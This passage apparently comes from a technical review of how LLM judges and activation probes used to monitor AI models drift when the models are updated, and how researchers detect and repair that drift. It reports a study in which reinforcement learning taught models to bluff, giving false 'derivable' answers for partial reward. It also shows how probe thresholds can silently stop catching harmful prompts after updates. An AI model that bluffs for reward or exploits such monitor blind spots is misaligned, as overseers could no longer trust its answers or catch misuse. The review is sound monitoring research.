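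Replacing a judge can cause problems even when the new judge is about as accurate as the old one. If the new judge corrects 60 of the old judge's mistakes in 1,000 comparisons and makes 60 new ones, accuracy stays the same but 12% of the verdicts change. Yang and colleagues did not report how many verdicts changed between releases, so we cannot tell from their results whether an evaluator could have safely replaced one release with another.

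They also warn about the software that extracts the verdict. In one of their experiments, it recorded "A" whenever it could not parse a judge's first answer. If a new judge formats its answers differently, such a rule could shift the results even if its verdicts match the old judge's. They recommend saving the raw answers and reporting how many the software failed to parse.

Keeping the old judge has a drawback too, because it may become less accurate as the target models change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three base models and three training methods to train judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. All nine judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers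 by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Unfamiliarity probably explains much of the loss on newer answers, because most of the judges trained on newer answers did worse on the *older* ones. That would not be expected if the newer answers were simply harder to judge. Replacing an old judge with a retrained one changed accuracy on the older answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points, which makes retraining the better choice in most of these cases. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

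### Tasks where the choice of judge matters less

Some replacements barely affect the results. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on 22 cybersecurity tasks, and 99.6% of about 437,500 verdicts stayed the same. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, a second judge changed each model's overall score by at most 1.7 points and left the ranking unchanged. Exam-style questions often have a definite correct answer, so a judge has much less room to apply its own standards than when deciding whether a chatbot was sycophantic.

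Replacing the judge can also change some target models' scores more than others'. In *MLIRBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about compilers, switching the judge from GPT-5.4 Mini to GPT-4.1 raised the target models' scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points out of 100. The difference between two models' scores could therefore change by up to 5.5 points, whereas rerunning the original judge changed each model's score by at most 1.15 points.

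### Pinned versions and retirement dates

The simplest precaution is to pin the version by using a model name that refers to one fixed snapshot. An undated name, or alias, may later point to a different snapshot without any change in the researcher's code. *REACT* (2026), a study of how to control a model's chain of thought, logged which version answered each request. In some of its tests, the snapshot of 18 July 2024 answered requests for "gpt-4o-mini". Such a log shows when the version changed, though it can't prevent the change.

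The judge's prompt needs pinning as well as the model. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, three versions of a ChatGPT judge gave eight identical outputs average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. The versions apparently differed in their prompts. The paper recommends never pooling scores from different judge versions.

Pinning works only while the provider keeps the model available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three judges in Petri 2.0, on 22 January 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point.

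Other platforms may follow different schedules. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, which affected Sunkavalli's study. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the Portuguese essays, but its provider then restricted access to it as a "legacy" model, so it could not grade the English ones.

OpenAI also notifies affected customers by email, and a model stops accepting requests through the standard API on its shutdown date. Even names that sound permanent can be retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest among the models whose retirement the company announced in May 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks whether the alias gpt-5-mini will keep working after its dated snapshot shuts down, and which model it will then point to. A reply gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-5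 snapshot and GPT-5.5 as its replacement.

Researchers can avoid retirement dates by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy of its weights. If the judge is hosted, they should score an anchor set with both the old and new versions before the old one is retired. If they save the old scores, they can also compare later versions with the retired one.

### Checks on a small set of items

For Sunkavalli's identity checks, every judge scored the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at three points during data collection. A change in the scores would have suggested that the provider had altered the model. The checks revealed that Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available when all 12 requests failed. But any request would have failed then, so this doesn't show how well 12 essays would detect a change in scoring while the model still responded.

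Such checks are now harder to run on Claude because Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the API version of 21 October 2026, and its newer models already rejected any non-default value. A researcher can still repeat each item several times and compare averages.

Sunkavalli tested a monitor that compares two known versions of the judge using 20 essays and no human scores. It takes the difference between the two versions' scores for each essay and uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is zero. For four of the five replacements, the monitor detected the change in at least 86% of simulations. It raised false alarms in 4–6% of cases.

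With 20 essays, the monitor could not reliably detect the 19-point change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. The differences between versions had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, so the standard error of the average difference was about 11 to 23 points. With 100 essays, the chance of detecting the change rose to 99%. More essays would not help detect a change in order that leaves the average the same, as in the five-transcript example.

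Zhang and Yang propose an audit that covers all three kinds of change with about 200 judge calls. Scoring 48 anchors twice with each version, for example, takes 192. The researcher checks the following in order:

1. If more than half of the anchors get the same score from the new judge, or if its average scores for sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 SD apart, do not use it.
2. If the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's ranking agrees with its own second run, score everything again with the new judge or keep the old one.
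3. If the versions put more than 10% of the anchors on different sides of the threshold, recalibrate.

Both tests in step 1 are necessary. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, the test based on sound and flawed items caught the collapsed Mistral judge only 51% of the time. When they added the test for a common score, they caught it in 84% of samples of 12 anchors and in every sample of 32. For the Qwen and Gemma judges, 16 to 24 anchors reproduced the full audit's result at least 94% of the time, as long as each sample included both sound and flawed items.

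The thresholds were chosen after much of the data on the open models had been seen, so two later replacements are a fairer test. GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 SD more strictly than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model scored them 0.42 SD more leniently than its smaller one. The audit cleared both new judges for use after recalibration. Rescoring the full pool with the two GPT models supported clearing GPT-5.5 but showed that the anchors had understated the change. The average shift was 0.73 SD on the pool, and the two models placed 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the threshold, compared with 12.5% of anchors.

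Step 2 is probably too strict. On all four pairs where Zhang and Yang measured repeatability, including the GPT pair, the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. Applied literally, the audit would lead to rescoring or keeping the old judge in all four cases, never to recalibration. Their tests on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs used only the thresholds from steps 1 and 3. To be usable, step 2 would have to specify how much lower the agreement between versions must be.

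### Finding out whether the judge or the target changed

These checks assume that the researcher knows when to look. A team monitoring a deployed model may see only a fall in its average score, which does not show whether the model or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing human-labelled anchors, whose text never changes, into the stream of live items. The target model's behaviour cannot affect these anchors, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

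A team that checks for a change after every new score will eventually seem to find one by chance. When Li re-ran an ordinary statistical test this way at the 5% level, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a balance of 1 and bets on each anchor that the judge has become stricter:

new balance = old balance × (1 + λ × (q − g))

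Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled so that 0.5 means no difference, and q is the average gap for the original judge. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the bets make no profit on average. If the judge becomes stricter, g falls and the balance tends to grow. Suppose q is 0.5, λ is 1, and g is 0.4 for every anchor under a stricter judge. The balance then grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors.

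Li ran ten such series on a set of chatbot answers rated on five criteria, with one series for each criterion and direction. If nothing has changed, each balance has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

A separate monitor checks for falling scores on live items. If it raises an alarm, the team waits to see whether the anchors also trigger one within a set number of items. If they do, the team attributes the falling scores to the judge, and otherwise to the target.

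Li tested the method with 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five live items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the target, but this was an easy test of attribution because the new judge was more lenient and the live monitor responds only to falling scores.

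In a harder test, the judge model stayed the same but was given a stricter prompt, which lowered the live scores as well. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. The anchors typically triggered the alarm after 370 items for chatbot answers and 205 for summaries. The method can fail with too few anchors. In another test, with 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 live items, it wrongly attributed to the target 48 of 60 changes that came entirely from the judge.

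In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the target model had also become worse. The method reports only a judge change in that case, because the live scores are no longer trustworthy. The team has to recalibrate the judge before checking whether the target has also become worse.

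## What happens when the model under a probe is updated

A probe takes the target model's own activations as input, so any update to the target also changes the instrument. A judge is usually a separate model from its target, so one can change while the other stays the same.

The two-number deception probe described earlier, with the weights (1.5, 0.5) and the constant −1, gives a transcript with the activations (2, −1) an 82% probability of deception. After the model is fine-tuned, the same transcript might produce the activations (1, −1). The score is then 0 and the probability 50%, although neither the transcript nor the probe has changed. This can happen because fine-tuning rewards a model for its outputs, and many different sets of activations can lead to the same output.

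A frozen probe is a probe that researchers fit on one version of a model and apply unchanged to another. They keep its weights, constant, layer and any numbers used to rescale the activations. Some also freeze the threshold, which makes a large difference to their results.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes detected four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, contains personal information, involves a high-stakes situation, or should be refused. Duan fitted each probe on the original model at six layers, using five different subsets of the training data, and applied it after up to 12 updates. This gave 2,520 tests, one for each combination of model, property, update, layer and subset.

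Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In three of these, Duan merged the added weights into the original ones. One (QLoRA) started from a quantised version of the original model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
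|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of cells | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning was clear in both models. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve a model's behaviour, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The fine-tuning percentages are less certain than 1,680 cells would suggest, because those cells come from only four training runs per model. QLoRA's higher figure may also reflect its training data, since the QLoRA runs used only safety data, whereas the LoRA figures average over general, safety and privacy data.

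The probes also differed from one another. These results cover all 12 updates:

| Property | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in sensitivity, 5% false positives | Median change in sensitivity, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% of cells | −13.8 points | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 36% | −8.7 | −10.0 |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21% | −6.9 | −11.7 |
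| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | −1.7 | −3.3 |

Privacy probes were the most fragile by AUROC, and refusal probes were the least fragile. Part of the gap comes from their different starting AUROCs. If the scores are roughly normal, a privacy probe's AUROC falls by 0.05 when it loses about a fifth of the separation between its two classes, but a refusal probe has to lose about a third for the same drop. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the high-stakes probes lost the most sensitivity, even though their AUROC changed little.

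Refusal probes may not be as stable under other fine-tuning runs. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The AUROC of ordinary probes fitted on XSTest, the prompt set Duan used for refusal, then fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average.

Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells to test whether the models had lost the information or only changed how they represented it. The retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a retrained one would reach about 0.898. In most cases, then, the updated model still represented the property, but in a way that the old probe's weights no longer matched.

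Most of Duan's probes read the end of the prompt. In a smaller check on 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Deception probes usually have to read responses, so the main results may understate their loss.

### When only the threshold fails

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it cannot show whether an old threshold still works. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze the threshold as well as the probe. They fitted probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds to publicly released updates of the same models. Some updates turned a base model into a chat model, and others replaced one release with the next.

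In 18 combinations of update and dataset, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes had a problem by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the combinations and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → its chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
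| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → its chat version | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last step of training | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, which is why the first is not exactly 15.12 / 1.01.)

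Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts follow a normal distribution, and its threshold flags 1% of them. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. If a model update raises every score, benign and harmful, by 1.29 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.04 standard deviations above the new benign mean and flags 15% of benign prompts. AUROC stays the same because the difference between any two scores has not changed.

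Suppose a monitoring team runs the probe on 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and the probe flags all the harmful ones. Before the update, the team would also get 99 false alarms, so about half the flags would be right. After it, there would be 1,485 false alarms, and only about one flag in sixteen would be right. With the detection rates that Shire and Kim measured for the first update in the table, the share of flags that were right would fall from 28% to 5%.

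The last update in the table had the opposite effect. The probe missed more than half of the harmful prompts it had previously flagged, and it raised almost no false alarms that could have alerted anyone to the problem.

Changes in the spread of the scores matter as well as changes in their average. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 20%, a 1% threshold flags about 2.6% of benign prompts. Shire and Kim modelled each benign prompt's new score as

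new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. In 63 cells from the second half of the study, this predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. Most of those rates had hardly moved, however. For the 22 that had, the model succeeded in 77% of cases, compared with 41% for a model that allowed only the average to change. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it explains a change in the rate but can't forecast one before the update.

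Some of the drift may come from the input format. In the first half of the study, chat models received prompts as plain text, without the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the model's, and eight of nine false-positive rates at least doubled. In the second half, they received their normal format, and only three of nine rates changed by a factor of two or more. In two of those three cases, the update had also changed the text around the prompt. But format can't explain why the rate tripled between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, because both are base models that normally receive plain text. It also can't explain the missed harmful prompts in the Mistral chat update.

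It is less clear why AUROC was so much more stable in Shire and Kim's study than in Duan's. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan's figures include all six layers tested. This could explain part of the difference, since Shire and Kim found AUROC losses of up to 0.106 at other layers. They also fitted each probe on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used about 600 at most. In Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.009, and they say they cannot separate the effects of model, data and task.

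Those runs also suggest that safety training is more likely to disturb a harmfulness probe than general training. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Shire and Kim think safety training may move benign prompts toward the harmful side of the probe, but they ran each kind of training only once.

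### Distilled models

Distillation trains a model on text written by a stronger one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted harmfulness probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had an ordinary chat successor and a distilled successor, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. With the probes frozen, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the XSTest benchmark and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark.

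The activations themselves had moved considerably. Tsatsos compared the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in each model and found that it had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two classes formed equal, round clouds of points, a probe that was off by an angle θ would keep cos θ of the separation between them. That would be 82–86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88–98%. Movement at right angles to a probe's weights doesn't change its score, so part of the rotation may not have affected the probe. Directions unrelated to safety had also rotated by similar amounts. Researchers therefore can't tell from the angle alone whether a probe still works.

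The threshold was again less stable than the ranking. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of one half, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models.

These probes may have transferred well partly because they responded to alarming words, which are the same for every model. On OR-Bench, their AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. A probe for deception might not transfer as well, because it may have few such words to rely on.

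### Frozen and refitted probes

If a frozen probe fails on an updated model, the information may have moved or disappeared, and refitting the probe can show which. A successful refitted probe shows that the new activations contain the information, but not that the model still represents it in the same way. Jayabahu therefore recommended reporting both frozen and refitted results when comparing models.

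Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a frozen probe to study models that had learned to bluff. The models had to decide whether a statement could be derived from a list of facts and rules. During reinforcement learning, they received a partial reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. After training, ten of the models gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the puzzles where the statement could not be derived.

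A probe fitted before the training still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly in all ten models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models' answers alone could not explain this, since a probe that detected only the answer would have had an AUROC of at most about 0.6. But with its original threshold, the probe classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, just as the models did. Someone who looked only at these classifications might have concluded that the models believed their false answers.

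Bottman and Oblomkov contrast this with studies that refitted probes after reinforcement learning. In one of those studies, the refitted probes stayed accurate, but their direction rotated. The frozen probe showed that the original direction still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle in these models.

The scores of the underivable puzzles had moved much more than those of the derivable ones, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not undo the shift. The shift was related to the bluffing and was not a general effect of further training, because the original threshold still gave 91–99.6% accuracy in models that stayed honest or became honest again.

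### Choosing a repair

Four repairs need different materials and restore different things:

| Repair | What the researcher needs | What it can restore | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe | Labelled examples, run through the new model | AUROC | The threshold, and whether the new probe measures the same property |
| Realign the activations | The same unlabelled prompts, run through both versions | AUROC | The false-positive rate |
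| Recompute the rescaling | Prompts with the same mix of classes as the probe's training set | The false-positive rate, roughly | Missed harmful prompts |
| Reset the threshold | Benign prompts like those the team expects | The false-positive rate | Missed harmful prompts |

Refitting a probe can take little work when its labels describe the prompt. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so the team can run its old labelled prompts through the new model. Refitting a deception probe is harder because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the new model represents as true, so the team may need new transcripts and new labels.

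Realignment avoids labels altogether. The researcher runs the same prompts through both versions and fits a matrix A that converts each new activation h′ into an approximation of the old one. The original probe then scores the converted activation:

score = w · (Ah′) + b

Duan tried this in 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and it succeeded in all 111. The criterion for success was lenient, requiring only that the repair recover half the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70, but recovery was close to complete. Privacy probes, for example, returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Pairing the prompts incorrectly made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on a real correspondence between the two versions.

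Shire and Kim tested how realignment affects a frozen threshold. They tried two kinds of matrix on three groups of nine updates each, including their own fine-tuning runs. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a matrix limited to rotations and reflections, it missed by that much in 13 of 27. In the second group of public updates, six of the nine false-positive rates had changed by less than a factor of 1.5 without any realignment, so ridge regression apparently moved some rates off target that had been close to it.

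A likely reason is that ridge regression pulls its estimates toward the average, which narrows the spread of the scores. If the spread shrank by a fifth, a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts would flag only about 0.2%. This does not contradict Duan's result, which concerned AUROC. Shire and Kim could not test how well realignment recovers lost AUROC, because their probes had hardly lost any.

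Recomputing the rescaling means taking a new average and standard deviation for each activation while keeping the probe's weights and threshold. The resulting false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target when the new values came from the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, but 5 to 24 times the target when they came from simulated live traffic that was 1% harmful. The original average lay between the harmful and benign prompts. An average taken from mostly benign traffic lies close to the benign prompts, so the probe scores them as more harmful than before.

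To reset the threshold, the researcher scores stored benign prompts with the new model and picks the score that 1% of them reach. In nine tests, this returned the average false-positive rate to 0.98–1.02 times its target. This accuracy is expected because the prompts used to check the rate came from the same collection as the stored ones. A single reset is less precise than the average. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold depends on roughly the tenth-highest score, so the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7–1.3%.

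The stored prompts also have to resemble real traffic. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. A check on ordinary prompts would have missed most of this increase. A team could avoid storing prompts by always flagging the same share of live traffic, but this would make the probe less sensitive when misuse increased. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts in simulated traffic from 1% to 5%, this method raised the threshold so much that the probe caught only 21–32% of the harmful prompts.

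Resetting the threshold does not measure how many harmful prompts the probe misses. In the largest case of drift, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 79.1% after it, but only 35.1% once the threshold was reset. Nearly all the apparent improvement came from flagging more prompts of every kind. To measure the detection rate, a team needs prompts already labelled as harmful. With 100 of them, an estimated rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

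Before choosing a repair, a team can check whether an update has changed the probe's false-positive rate by counting how many stored benign prompts exceed the old threshold. In a wider test on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this count detected 93.6% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while Duan's AUROC criteria detected 1.9%. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold requires the same prompts, so a team that keeps them can do both. If AUROC has also fallen, the team can realign the activations first and then set a threshold on the realigned scores.

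### Probes that transfer between models

Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the problem by changing what the probe reads. They choose 300 or 600 reference examples, which they call anchors, and describe each new input by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor. (Unlike the anchor sets used to monitor judges, these examples are part of the instrument.) They join the activations from all layers into one long list, g, and measure the angle between the input x and each anchor aᵢ:

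distance to anchor i = arccos[ g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ]

With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 distances, whatever the number and width of its layers. A probe fitted on one model's distances can therefore run on another model's. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label its outputs.

This helped with the refusal training described earlier. On Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 of AUROC, while anchored probes lost at most 0.012. On the 3B model, ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 and anchored probes lost 0.03 to 0.04. The improvement may come more from combining layers than from the anchors. Anchored probes that used a single layer were often no better than ordinary ones, and on the 7B model they lost up to 0.13. An ordinary probe on the same combined layers would be a useful comparison.

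Anchored probes also worked between separately developed models. For these transfers, Bakker and Louizos used labelled data from the other models to choose which source probe to transfer. When predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, probes fitted and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.818, and transferred probes had 0.780. Since chance is 0.5, the transferred probes kept 88% (0.280 / 0.318) of the above-chance performance. They kept 85% when detecting unsafe replies. By contrast, when the researchers moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have layers of the same width, the probes were no better than chance on factual questions.

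Transfer reduced sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate more than it reduced AUROC. In one test, probes predicted whether a model would call its own reply safe. After transfer, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while sensitivity at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. The tests of updated models measured only AUROC, so they do not show whether a frozen threshold would also stay accurate with anchored probes.

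Some transferred probes did little better than chance. On maths problems, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. Transferred probes had worked well on factual questions with the same model. Without labels from the new model, a team would have had no direct way to tell the failure from the success, because a transferred probe returns a score for every input either way.
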